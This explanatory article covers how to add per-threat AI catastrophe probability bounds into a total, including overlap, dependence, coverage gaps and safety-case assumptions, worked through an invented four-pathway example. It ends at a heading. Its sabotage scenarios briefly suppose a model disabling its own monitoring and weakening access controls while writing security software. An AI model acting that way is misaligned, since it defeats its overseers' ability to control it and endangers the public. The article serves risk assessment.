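# Adding up catastrophe probabilities across AI threat pathways: union bounds, overlap and dependence

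## Why AI risk is bounded threat by threat, and what a total would mean

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier AI, assess the dangers one threat at a time. One team tests whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Another tests how well it breaks into computer networks, and others study whether it might sabotage its developer's work or how easily an outsider could steal it. But what matters to the people who would live with the consequences is the chance of a catastrophe by any route. Combining the separate results into that one probability takes probability theory, and much of the difficulty lies in knowing what the separate numbers refer to.

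### Safety cases and their threat models

A developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry had the first formal safety cases in 1965, and the practice has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the requirements that the system must meet, and the arguments connect them to the evidence, such as test results and expert reviews. The scope lists the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who may use the system and which safeguards run alongside it. The developer bears the burden of proof, since a reviewer starts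 by assuming that the system is unsafe.

In the sample that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer must show that the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to adapt the method to AI, gives 0.1% as an example of an acceptable ceiling over the deployment window, the time the system operates before somebody has to reassess it. Both numbers are illustrations and they are very far apart, but both are ceilings on catastrophe in general, with no mention of biology or hacking.

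Nobody can directly test the claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe", so Clymer and colleagues have the developer replace it with a list of narrower claims. For example, the developer might claim that the system will not develop weapons of mass destruction, or that its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy) will not leave the company's servers. Each claim is based on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause a catastrophe with an AI system, and how.

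AI risk is bounded threat by threat because each threat calls for different evidence. To argue that a model cannot help with a biological weapon, a team lists the strategies an attacker might use and devises stand-in tasks that anyone following those strategies would have to master. It then trains the model to do those tasks as well as possible and checks that the model still fails. These tests don't measure the risk of theft, which depends on the thieves' skill and the company's computer security. The obvious test for theft is to have outside auditors attempt a break-in. For sabotage, testers assume that the model is pursuing its best available strategy for causing harm, and they count how often the monitoring catches or misses it.

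Company policy and regulation also treat risks one by one. OpenAI commits to maintaining a threat model, with its own capability thresholds, for each category of risk it tracks, according to passages reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to write scenarios for "each identified systemic risk", and then to test, model and estimate risk by risk. Systemic risk is the European term for harm on a very large scale.

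Methods for combining separate threats into a total risk are much less developed. Established risk management calls this step aggregation, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is "often absent or left implicit" in developers' safety frameworks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) observes that public risk scenarios tend to stay inside one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and that attempts to quantify risk tend to neglect how the probabilities of different events depend on each other. Even *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a careful quantitative effort, demonstrates its six-step method in only one domain, AI-assisted cyber offence.

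### Why passing every threat leaves the total open

A catastrophe is a harmful outcome with a stated severity threshold and a stated period, for example an event with 1,000 or more deaths within one year. A pathway is one route to a catastrophe, treated as an event that either happens in that period or does not. A per-threat bound is a number that the developer argues is at least as high as the probability of one pathway, though the true probability may be well below it. The total risk is the probability that at least one catastrophe happens in the period, by any pathway.

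Suppose a developer accepts any threat with an annual probability under 1% and faces ten pathways at 0.5% each. All ten pass however much they overlap, but the total risk depends on the overlap. If no two can occur in the same year, the total is 5%, five times the ceiling for each threat. If all ten always occur together, say because a single failure sets them off, the total is only 0.5%.

The verdicts also depend on how the threats are divided. A threat at 2% fails this developer's test, but splitting it into four separate parts of 0.5% lets each part pass, even though the total risk is the same.

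An invented example makes the problem easier to handle. An imaginary developer runs one model for one year, and a catastrophe means a single event with 1,000 or more deaths. The developer has argued for four bounds:

| Pathway (invented example) | What happens | Bound for the year |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Someone uses the model to help make or release a biological weapon, and a catastrophe follows | 0.4% |
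| Cyberattack | Someone uses the model to attack computer systems, and a catastrophe follows | 0.3% |
| Sabotage by the model | The model works against its developer's intentions and causes a catastrophe | 0.2% |
| Theft of the model | An outsider steals the weights and causes a catastrophe with the stolen copy | 0.1% |
| Naive sum | | 1.0% |

The sum is naive because it assumes that the entries can be added. The figures are round numbers chosen for convenience and aren't based on any real system. They are not small, since 1.0% is ten times the example ceiling in Clymer and colleagues (own arithmetic). Each row gives the probability of a catastrophe, not just of the first step towards one. The annual probability that thieves steal the weights might be well above 0.1%, yet in most years with a theft they might do nothing with the weights that kills 1,000 people.

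### Events on a sheet of squares

A sheet of paper with 1,000 equal squares can represent the coming year, with each square standing for one equally likely way the year might go. An event is a set of squares, and its probability is its share of the sheet. If we treat the bounds in the invented example as the true probabilities for now, we colour four squares blue for the years with a biological-misuse catastrophe and three red for the years with a cyberattack catastrophe.

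The union of the two events ("at least one of them happens") consists of every square with any colour on it. Their intersection ("both happen") consists of the squares with both colours. Say there is one of those. Then six squares carry colour, and the union has a probability of 0.6%, while the two separate probabilities add up to 0.7%, because addition counts the shared square twice. In symbols, with B for the blue event and C for the red one:

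P(B or C) = P(B) + P(C) − P(B and C)

The last term is never negative, so the plain sum is at least as large as the probability of the union. This result, called the union bound, holds for any number of events.

The marginal probability of the cyberattack catastrophe is its share of the whole sheet, three squares in 1,000, whether or not the biological catastrophe happens. Its conditional probability, given that the biological catastrophe happens, is the share of blue squares that are also red, which is one in four. Learning that the biological catastrophe had happened would therefore raise the probability of the cyberattack catastrophe from 0.3% to 25%. Two events are dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. If these two were independent, the probability would stay at 0.3%.

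Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers may attach probabilities to the claims in a safety case and combine them by two rules:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

The upright bar means "given". The second rule gives the correct result for the sheet. Two of the 996 squares without blue are red, so the rule gives 1 − (1 − 2/996) × (1 − 4/1000), which is 0.6%, the same as counting squares (own arithmetic). Anyone who uses the marginal 3/1000 instead of the conditional 2/996 is assuming independence, perhaps without noticing, and gets just under 0.7%.

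Assuming independence gives a short formula for the total. If a developer has n AI systems, each with the same chance p of causing an unacceptable outcome, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Clymer and colleagues mention this formula but reject it. A developer who catches one system in a failed attempt will probably tighten controls or withdraw the others, which lowers the odds that later attempts succeed. But systems that fail without being noticed may have learned something about the controls, which would raise those odds.

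Safety arguments often contain conditional probabilities that look like marginal ones. Suppose the developer in the invented example reached its 0.2% for sabotage by pointing to software that monitors everything the model does. That argument no longer holds if a copy of the model is running somewhere without the monitors, so the 0.2% is a conditional bound, meaning it holds only if a stated assumption is true. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers justify such assumptions in a separate step, for instance that the weights are secure from human thieves or that customers will obey the terms of service. A conditional bound can go into a sum only after someone has accounted for the cases in which its assumption fails.

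### What has to match before anyone adds

In practice, the probabilities for different threats come from different teams, and the first thing to check is whether they describe the same outcome, because definitions of catastrophe vary a great deal. Clymer and colleagues speak of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. It also counts only incidents that happen by one of three routes: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; and the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

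If the biological team bounds the chance of 1,000 deaths and the cyber team bounds the chance of a billion dollars in losses, the sum of their bounds limits the chance that at least one of these happens, which may not be what anyone set out to limit. Every event with 1,000 deaths is also an event with more than 50, so a bound on the milder outcome covers the more severe one, but not the other way around. Similarly, a bound on the chance that the weights leave the servers also covers any catastrophe that requires them to leave, though it is much too high a bound for the catastrophe itself.

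Ziosi and colleagues point out that the harms from frontier AI range from financial loss to mass death to violations of rights, and may not be measurable on a common scale. A total probability avoids part of that problem because it depends only on whether an outcome crosses a shared threshold. It therefore treats an event with 1,000 deaths the same as one with a million. Expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity and summed over outcomes, does distinguish them, but it needs that common scale.

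The bounds also have to cover the same length of time. A bound of 0.3% per quarter allows up to 1.2% over a year (own arithmetic), so a quarterly figure in a column of annual ones makes the total too low. A year that begins on release day also leaves out part of the exposure on two of the four pathways. Members of the public can misuse a model only once they have access to it, but a thief can take the weights, and the model can sabotage its developer's work, while it is still in internal use. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release, and want them to follow a system from development through to decommissioning, as safety cases in other industries do.

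Bounds for different threats may also cover different deployments. The biological bound may rest on filters in the public chat service, while the sabotage bound concerns copies that write code inside the company. Their sum omits biological misuse by insiders and sabotage by the public copies, so it is not a total for either deployment. Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments (a system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with large computing resources) from control arguments (it could not do so given the present safeguards). A bound based on inability carries over from one deployment to another, but a bound based on control holds only where the same safeguards are in place.

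Finally, the entries must be absolute probabilities, and few AI assessments produce any. Most published estimates measure what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues call such capability scores inputs to a risk model rather than its output, since harm also depends on who the attackers are, what they aim at and how the attack unfolds. The European code accepts a label such as "moderate" as an estimate of risk, but such labels can't be added into a total. Relative estimates can't be added without the baseline probability either, because a model that doubles the chance of an attack adds 0.01 percentage points if the chance was 0.01%, and one point if it was 1%.

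Even if the four bounds in the invented example meet all of these conditions, three questions about the 1.0% remain. Could a catastrophe arise by a route that none of the four pathways includes? How far could the sum exceed the true total if some catastrophes count under two pathways? How confident can anyone be in the sum when each bound is an estimate that could be wrong?

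## What is proved about the sum of several probabilities

If all four bounds in the invented example are true, the chance of a catastrophe by any of the four pathways is at most 1.0%. This follows from the union bound, which George Boole published in 1854. Later mathematicians worked out how far the true total can fall below the sum, and how much a developer can safely subtract for overlap.

### Why the sum is never too low

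The proof only takes counting. Look at one square on the sheet of 1,000, that is, one way the year might go, and let N be the number of pathways that lead to a catastrophe in that year. If N is 0, the square adds nothing to the total risk and nothing to the sum. If N is 1, it adds one square to each. If N is 2 or more, it still adds only one square to the total risk, because the total records whether any catastrophe happened, but it adds N squares to the sum. No square adds more to the total risk than to the sum, so for any pathways A1 to An:

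P(A1 or A2 or … or An) ≤ P(A1) + P(A2) + … + P(An)

Replacing each probability on the right with its per-threat bound cannot lower that side, so the inequality still holds. This is true even if the pathways influence each other or two of them happen in the same year. A developer can therefore add up the bounds without showing that the pathways are independent or defining them so that they never overlap.

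Overlap makes the sum higher than the total. *Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) proves a general formula for the error. In its simplest case, the excess is the average number of pathways beyond the first that occur in a year, so a year with three pathways contributes two. On the two-colour sheet, the whole excess came from the one shared square.

The theorem also implies that splitting a threat into parts cannot lower the sum. If a 2% threat is split into four parts, each part can fall under a 1% per-threat ceiling, but their probabilities still add up to at least 2%. A ceiling on the sum is therefore much harder to evade than a ceiling on each threat.

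The theorem can't show whether its inputs are correct. If the real probability of sabotage were 0.5% instead of 0.2%, the total in the invented example could reach 1.3%, even if the addition were correct (own arithmetic). The theorem also covers only the listed pathways, and a conditional bound limits its pathway only while the assumption behind it holds. Checking the inputs, the list and the assumptions requires evidence. A mistake in one bound has a limited effect, since a bound that is too low by 0.3 percentage points makes the sum too low by at most 0.3 points.

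### The range of possible totals

At least one pathway happens whenever the most likely one does, so the total can't be smaller than the largest single probability. Together with the union bound, this gives a range:

largest P(Ai) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ the sum of all P(Ai), or 1 if the sum is larger than 1

*Bounds for the probability of a union* (Platz, 1982), a Danish survey written for a reactor safety project, credits Boole with both limits. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet later proved that nobody can improve on them using the separate probabilities alone, and they are often called Fréchet limits. For the invented example, the limits are 0.4% and 1.0% if we treat the four figures as exact probabilities. If the figures are only upper bounds, the upper limit still holds but the lower one does not, because the true total might be close to zero.

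Where the total falls within the range depends on how the pathways relate to each other (own arithmetic):

| How the four pathways relate (invented example) | At least one happens | Two or more happen |
|---|---|---|
| They exclude each other | 1.0% | 0% |
| They are independent | 0.9965% | 0.0035% |
| They are nested: each happens only in years when all the more likely ones do | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The average number of catastrophes per year is 0.01 in all three rows, because dependence changes only how they are spread over the years. Positive dependence, where one catastrophe makes another more likely, clusters them in the same years. This lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year and raises the chance of several. The second effect can be much larger than the first. The probability of a biological and a cyberattack catastrophe in the same year is 0.0012% if the two are independent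 and 0.3% if they are nested, which is 250 times as high (own arithmetic).

Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, describe what makes failures in real systems positively or negatively dependent. Components from one vendor, with the same repair history or in the same fire, tend to fail together. Negative dependence can come from a trade-off. If one of two safety systems wears out sooner because it always responds first, the other stays fresher, and the two are less likely to fail together. An AI developer might see both patterns. One trick for getting past a model's filters could help both bioweapon makers and hackers. A developer who withdraws a model after a first disaster makes a second one less likely.

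In practice, a shared weakness raises each pathway's marginal probability, which the comparison holds fixed, so the comparison does not show that shared weaknesses make a system safer. Suppose, as another invented case, that a flaw in the filters turns up in 1% of years, and that in such a year two pathways each have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, against 0.2% in other years. Each marginal probability is then about 0.4%, their sum is 0.80%, and the total is about 0.76% if the two are independent within each kind of year. A team that studied only the years without the flaw would report 0.2% for each pathway and 0.4% for the sum, about half the true total (own arithmetic). The addition is sound in both cases, but the team's figures are too low because they leave out the flaw.

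Some developers may want to report the independence figure, since it is slightly lower than the sum. Ferson and colleagues show that, for two events with positive or zero dependence, this figure does not understate the probability that at least one happens. For more than two events, checking each pair is not enough. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, three events each have a probability of one half: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and both land the same way up. Any two of these events are independent, but at least one of the three always happens, whereas full independence would give a probability of 87.5%. Platz reports that association, a strong form of positive dependence that involves all the events at once, is sufficient.

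*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) gives the highest possible probability that at least one event happens when every pair of events is independent. It is the sum of the probabilities minus the largest probability times the sum of the others, or 100% if the others add up to more than 100%. For the invented example this gives 0.9976%, slightly below the sum (own arithmetic). The paper also proves that pairwise independence never lowers the upper limit by more than a quarter, however many events there are.

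### When the sum is close and when it is useless

If the pathways are independent and their probabilities small, the sum is only slightly higher than the chance of at least one catastrophe. The chance that any two pathways both lead to catastrophe is the product of two small numbers, and these products add up to less than half the square of the sum. *Algorithmic Aspects of Todas Theorem* (2025) works out the gap for any number of equally likely independent failures. When the true chance of at least one failure is 10%, the sum exceeds it by at most 0.54 percentage points. In the invented example the gap is 0.0035 points, so proving independence would take a great deal of work and gain the developer almost nothing.

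Positive dependence can make the gap between the sum and the total probability of catastrophe much larger, even when every probability is tiny. The sum can exceed the total by a factor of up to the number of pathways, as it did for the ten pathways that always occurred together. Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017) note in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* that the sum divided by the number of events is the best lower limit on the total for someone who knows only the sum. A reader who knows just that four pathways add up to 1.0% can place the total only between 0.25% and 1.0%. Knowing that the largest is 0.4% raises the lower limit to 0.4%.

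The union bound soon becomes useless when the probabilities are large. Four pathways at 30% each add up to 120%, which is above the 100% limit on any probability. If the pathways are independent, the probability that at least one leads to catastrophe is 76%. If we know only that each pair is independent, it can be as high as 93%, and with no information about dependence it can be anything from 30% to 100% (own arithmetic).

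Even so, once the sum is capped at 100%, it is never more than e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the independence figure, as Ramachandra and Natarajan explain. Here e is the base of natural logarithms. The ratio approaches this limit as the number of events grows, if their probabilities are equal and add up to 100%.

### Subtracting known overlaps

A developer who knows something about the overlaps can do better than the plain sum. The formula for two events subtracts the probability that both happen. The version for four events, called inclusion–exclusion, goes on alternating:

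P(at least one) = S1 − S2 + S3 − S4

S1 is the plain sum. S2 adds up the probabilities of all six pairs (each being the chance that both events in the pair happen), S3 does the same for the four possible triples, and S4 is the chance that all four happen. The formula gives the exact total, but it needs 15 probabilities, and with ten pathways it would need 1,023. The Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni gave his name to a set of inequalities for people who have to stop early. Stopping after S1 or S3 gives an upper bound, and stopping after S2 gives a lower one. The table shows why, by listing how often each formula counts a single year, which it should count exactly once (own arithmetic):

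| Pathways that happen in the year | S1 | S1 − S2 | S1 − S2 + S3 | S1 − S2 + S3 − S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 |

Subtracting the probability of every pair removes too much when three or more pathways are catastrophic in the same year. A year with three counts as zero, and a year with four counts as minus two. Yang and colleagues point out that the resulting lower bound can be negative when many events overlap.

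So a developer who wants a ceiling may subtract the overlaps of some pairs but not all of them. The statistician David Hunter showed in 1976 which ones can be subtracted. If each pathway is a point, a spanning tree is a set of lines that connects all the points without forming a closed loop. Subtracting the overlap of every pair joined by a line in the tree still leaves an upper bound. If N pathways happen in the same year, the sum of the probabilities counts that year N times. At most N − 1 lines can join those N points without forming a loop, so the formula subtracts the year at most N − 1 times and still counts it at least once. If three lines formed a triangle, a year in which all three pathways happen would be counted three times and subtracted three times, so the total would leave it out.

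Different trees give different upper bounds. *An upper bound for the probability of a union* (Hunter, 1976) adapts a standard algorithm to find the lowest. The adapted algorithm takes the overlaps one at a time, from largest to smallest, and skips any that would close a loop.

In the invented example, suppose theft overlaps biological misuse by 0.05%, since a thief might use the stolen copy to make a biological weapon, and overlaps cyberattack by 0.03%. The two lines from theft form no loop, and a third line can join sabotage to any of the others with nothing to subtract. The total is therefore at most 1.0% − 0.05% − 0.03% = 0.92% (own arithmetic).

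A developer needs only upper bounds on the probabilities of the four pathways, but it needs lower bounds on the overlaps. Evidence that theft and biological misuse overlap by *at most* 0.05% does not justify subtracting anything, because the true overlap might be zero. Ramachandra and Natarajan cite a proof that Hunter's bound is the best possible when the overlaps are known only through lower bounds. Few developers are likely to have evidence for such bounds, because safety teams usually argue that catastrophes are unlikely, and a lower bound requires arguing that a particular catastrophe has at least a given probability.

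Structural engineers faced the same problem earlier, because a bridge or building frame can fail in several ways under one load. Ove Ditlevsen published a bound for such structures in 1979, and Haukaas (2024), in *System Reliability*, writes it out for four components. The engineer lists the failure modes in some order and, for each mode after the first, subtracts its largest overlap with any earlier mode from the sum of the modes' probabilities. The resulting ceiling depends on the order. In the invented example, putting theft last subtracts only the 0.05% overlap and gives a ceiling of 0.95%, while putting theft first subtracts both overlaps and gives 0.92% (own arithmetic). Haukaas recommends trying every order. Each one gives a valid ceiling, so the developer can use the lowest.

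Ditlevsen (1982), in *System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning*, describes these bounds as very narrow when the structure is highly reliable and most of the correlations between its safety margins are below about 0.5. Platz tried several of the bounds on a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system's failure back to failures of its parts. Ten combinations of failed parts could bring this system down, and many of them shared parts. The exact probability of failure was 5.80%. The plain sum gave 6.31%, and Hunter's and Ditlevsen's bounds both gave 6.05%, which removes about half of the excess.

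The benefit was greater in another of Platz's examples, where the probabilities of ten events added up to 141%. Hunter's bound lowered the upper limit to 91.8%, and Ditlevsen's lowered it to 96.9%. For AI pathways with probabilities well below 1%, the reduction in percentage points is smaller unless the pathways overlap heavily.

Hunter's bound isn't always the lowest upper bound that the pairwise overlaps allow. Ramachandra and Natarajan give four events with probabilities of 35%, 19%, 13% and 20%, and the exact overlap of every pair. The sum is 87% and Hunter's bound is 80% (own arithmetic), but a computer search over every consistent pattern of dependence shows that the probability of at least one event can't exceed 78.4%. The search needs exact overlaps, though, and the number of patterns doubles with each added event.

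### Adding up expected harm

Expected harm, which accounts for severity, can also be added across pathways without assuming independence. If each square of the sheet lists how many people each pathway kills in that year, the average number of deaths per year is the same whether one adds the pathways on each square and then averages over the sheet, or averages each pathway over the sheet and then adds the averages. If a biological catastrophe in the invented example kills 10,000 people and a cyberattack catastrophe kills 2,000, then at annual probabilities of 0.4% and 0.3% the expected deaths are 40 and 6 a year, or 46 together (own arithmetic).

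If one event falls under two pathways, such as an epidemic that a thief causes with a stolen model, its deaths are counted twice and the sum is too high. The same happens when adding probabilities.

But the 46 holds only if the two disasters kill as many people together as they would separately, a condition the union bound doesn't need. An epidemic might kill far more people if a cyberattack had shut down the hospitals. If the two coincide on one square in 1,000 and kill 50,000 people when they do, then three squares have a biological catastrophe alone, two have a cyberattack alone, and one has both. The expected deaths are 30 + 4 + 50 = 84 a year, almost twice the 46, even though the overlap lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe from 0.7% to 0.6% (own arithmetic).

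The rule that averages add still holds, but it doesn't apply to the two teams' figures, because each team estimated deaths as if the other's disaster could not happen. If each team instead counted the deaths in every year when its own pathway happens, including all 50,000 in the joint year, the sum would be 134, which is too high but is an upper bound. To produce such a figure, the biological team would have to know how often hospitals are offline during an epidemic, which depends on the other team's threat.

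Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, describes a large class of cases in which expected harm under the worst possible dependence is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times what it would be under independence. The bound holds when each further event adds no more harm than it would have added with fewer events already under way. The epidemic with hospitals offline does not meet this condition. Expected deaths there would be about 46.5 under independence, and one shared square already multiplies that by 1.8. If the cyberattack catastrophe happened only in years with a biological one, expected deaths would be 160, or 3.4 times the independence figure, while the chance of at least one of the two would fall to 0.4% (own arithmetic).

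## Pathway definitions: overlaps, gaps and scenarios that cross threat models

The union bound applies only to the listed pathways, so the sum of their probabilities is an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe only if every catastrophe falls under at least one of them. This property is called coverage.

On the sheet of 1,000 squares, put a cross on every year with a catastrophe, whatever caused it. Under coverage, every cross sits on a coloured square, so there can't be more crosses than coloured squares. If three crosses sit on blank squares, the total can be as high as 1.3% while the sum is still 1.0% (own arithmetic). The general formula therefore needs one more entry, the residual term R:

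P(catastrophe) ≤ P(A1) + … + P(An) + R

R is the probability of a catastrophe by any route outside the listed pathways. The four invented pathways leave out several routes. One is a chemical weapon, which is neither a biological weapon nor a cyberattack. Another is an accident, such as a flood that kills 1,000 people after a model running a dam opens the gates because of a faulty sensor reading. That flood involves no misuse, theft or sabotage.

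### How complete the lists are

AI risk assessments usually work from a short list of threats. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Frontier developers typically test for only the first three. Chin calls the choice of categories in the wider literature "fairly subjective". Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001) had already pointed out, in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, that two sound methods for listing a problem's scenarios can produce different lists.

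Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no objective test for when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of attack methods, coverage is partial. They suggest that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk, which may be good enough for comparing countermeasures but not for showing that a system is safe. If the list of scenarios is incomplete, a sum of upper bounds for each threat is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the total risk, because the individual bounds may be too high and the sum leaves out the missing scenarios.

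Some methods make gaps less likely. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) has assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the parts of society it could affect, instead of starting from the threats that people already talk about. One developer whose policy appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* holds periodic workshops with outside experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes, and designs a new test for each one it finds. But Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and Touzet and colleagues note that safety cases do not aim to cover a comprehensive set of scenarios.

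### Overlaps, gaps and tie-breaking rules

Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and use the model to make a biological weapon. The resulting catastrophe falls under both biological misuse and theft. Counting it twice keeps the sum valid as an upper bound, but if each team assumes the other has counted it, both may leave it out and the sum may be too low.

The table is based on the assumptions that the four figures are exact, this case has a probability of 0.05%, and no other cases overlap. The true total is then 0.95% (own arithmetic).

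| Who counts a biological attack with stolen weights (invented example) | Biological misuse | Theft | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both teams | 0.40% | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| The theft team only | 0.35% | 0.10% | 0.95% |
| Neither team | 0.35% | 0.05% | 0.90% |

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, say that scenario categories should not overlap, so that no event appears twice. To meet this condition, a developer needs a rule that assigns each catastrophe to one pathway. A first-cause rule uses the threat that started the chain of events, so it classes a biological attack that uses stolen model weights as theft. A decisive-step rule uses the step that directly caused the deaths, so it classes the same attack as biological misuse.

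Both rules fit the scenario trees that analysts draw. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, describes a tree of scenarios that starts from an initiating event, and notes that branches of two different trees can end in the same state. The first-cause rule classifies a catastrophe by its initiating event, and the decisive-step rule classifies it by its end state.

Either rule can also open a gap. Suppose an engineer publishes the weights by mistake and a stranger uses them to make a biological weapon. The original, overlapping definitions count this as biological misuse. Under a first-cause rule, the biological team excludes it because it began with an accident. The table has no row for accidents, and the case doesn't count as theft because nobody stole the weights. The decisive-step rule fails when people can disagree about which step was decisive. If the model disables its own monitoring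 and a criminal then uses it for a cyberattack that the monitors would have stopped, the cyber and sabotage teams can each reasonably leave the case to the other.

Any such rule therefore needs a default owner for cases that fit nowhere. The benefit is also small, since the rule lowers the sum in the table by only 0.05 points. A developer who can show that the overlap is at least that large can subtract 0.05 points by Hunter's method and keep the broad definitions.

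### Bounds that rest on the same assumption

A compound scenario is a catastrophe that requires events from two or more threat models. The sum can omit such scenarios even when the list of pathways looks complete, because each team studies its own threat and treats the rest of the world as fixed.

Say all four teams in the invented example assumed that the company's security system, which checks every login and every request to the model, works as intended all year. Call this assumption N. Each team has shown that its pathway has at most a certain probability *given N*. Write b1 to bn for these bounds. Every year is either one in which N holds or one in which it fails, so:

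P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | N) × P(N) + P(catastrophe | not N) × P(not N)

If the list covers every catastrophe in the years when N holds, the union bound applies to those years, and P(catastrophe | N) is at most b1 + … + bn. P(N) can't be more than 1, and neither can P(catastrophe | not N). Replacing both with 1 gives the conditional-bound inequality:

P(catastrophe) ≤ b1 + … + bn + P(not N)

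If the security system fails in 2% of years, the ceiling in the invented example rises from 1.0% to 3.0% (own arithmetic), and two-thirds of it comes from an event that none of the four teams studied.

The inequality is pessimistic, since it treats every year with a failed security system as a year with a catastrophe. If the developer can show that a catastrophe follows in at most 10% of such years, the ceiling becomes 98% × 1.0% + 2% × 10%, or 1.18% (own arithmetic). But the developer would have to justify the 10%, which describes a situation it has tried hard to avoid and has probably never observed.

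When the teams made different assumptions, N stands for all of the assumptions together, and the union bound limits the chance that at least one of them fails. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this version of the bound to the claims inside a safety case, under the name "sum of doubts". The paper ties the bound to independence, which it does not need. For a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, it finds that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. If a developer's four bounds rest on seven assumptions, each 99.3% certain, the correction is 4.9 percentage points, almost five times the sum of the four bounds (own arithmetic).

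Barrett and colleagues also propose a category of "contextual doubt" for conditions that a safety case depends on but the developer can't control. Many assumptions behind AI risk bounds are of this kind, such as how fast hospitals respond or whether a cloud provider's security holds.

Sometimes the assumption concerns another pathway on the list. The biological, cyber and sabotage teams might all assume that nobody steals the weights. Suppose thieves steal them in 2% of years, and a catastrophe with the stolen copy follows in 5% of those years, which gives the 0.1% in the theft row. The inequality would add the full 2% to the other three bounds, for a ceiling of 2.9%. The ceiling is only 0.9% + 0.1%, or 1.0% again (own arithmetic), if the three bounds hold for the company's own copies whether or not the weights are stolen, and if the theft row covers everything thieves might do with the stolen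 copy. The second condition fails if the security team considered only cyberattacks with the stolen copy.

The most general assumption is that the argument for a bound contains no serious mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) starts from the same split, where N is the event that the argument is sound. In its example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If the chance of a hidden flaw in the argument is one in a thousand, and the chance of the disaster given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

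How much this matters depends on the size of the bound. An extra one in a million makes no visible difference to a sum of 1.0%. But the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues aims for one in ten million per year, and the same allowance for error is ten times that target (own arithmetic). The error rates in the example are plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals.

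### One event that makes another more likely

The theft bound in the invented example is 0.1%. Suppose it holds only while the company's access controls work, and suppose the model, while writing security software for the company, weakens those controls in 5% of years. In such a year the chance of a catastrophe through theft is 4%. The marginal probability of the theft pathway is then:

95% × 0.1% + 5% × 4% = 0.095% + 0.2% = 0.295%

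This is almost three times the bound, and it raises the sum of the four pathways from 1.0% to 1.195% (own arithmetic). As with the flaw in the filters, the error is in the input rather than the addition, because 0.1% was not the marginal probability.

This can happen even if neither team is careless. The sabotage team left out the weakened controls because they don't kill anyone themselves. The security team left them out because it studied the controls as designed. If both teams had applied the first-cause rule, the security team could even have argued that the whole scenario belonged to sabotage.

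The developer could use the cruder inequality here, but adding the full 5% gives 5.1%, about 17 times as high as 0.295%. The lower figure depends on estimating the 4%. Reducing the 5% chance of weakened controls would also help, but the developer would need to bring it down to about 0.25% to keep the extra risk below 0.01 percentage points (own arithmetic).

AI systems make this kind of dependence likely because one model supplies abilities that several threats rely on. Jackson and colleagues observe that a model good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Most current risk models treat such steps as independent, which Jackson and colleagues find is rarely justified.

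### Two events that are catastrophic only together

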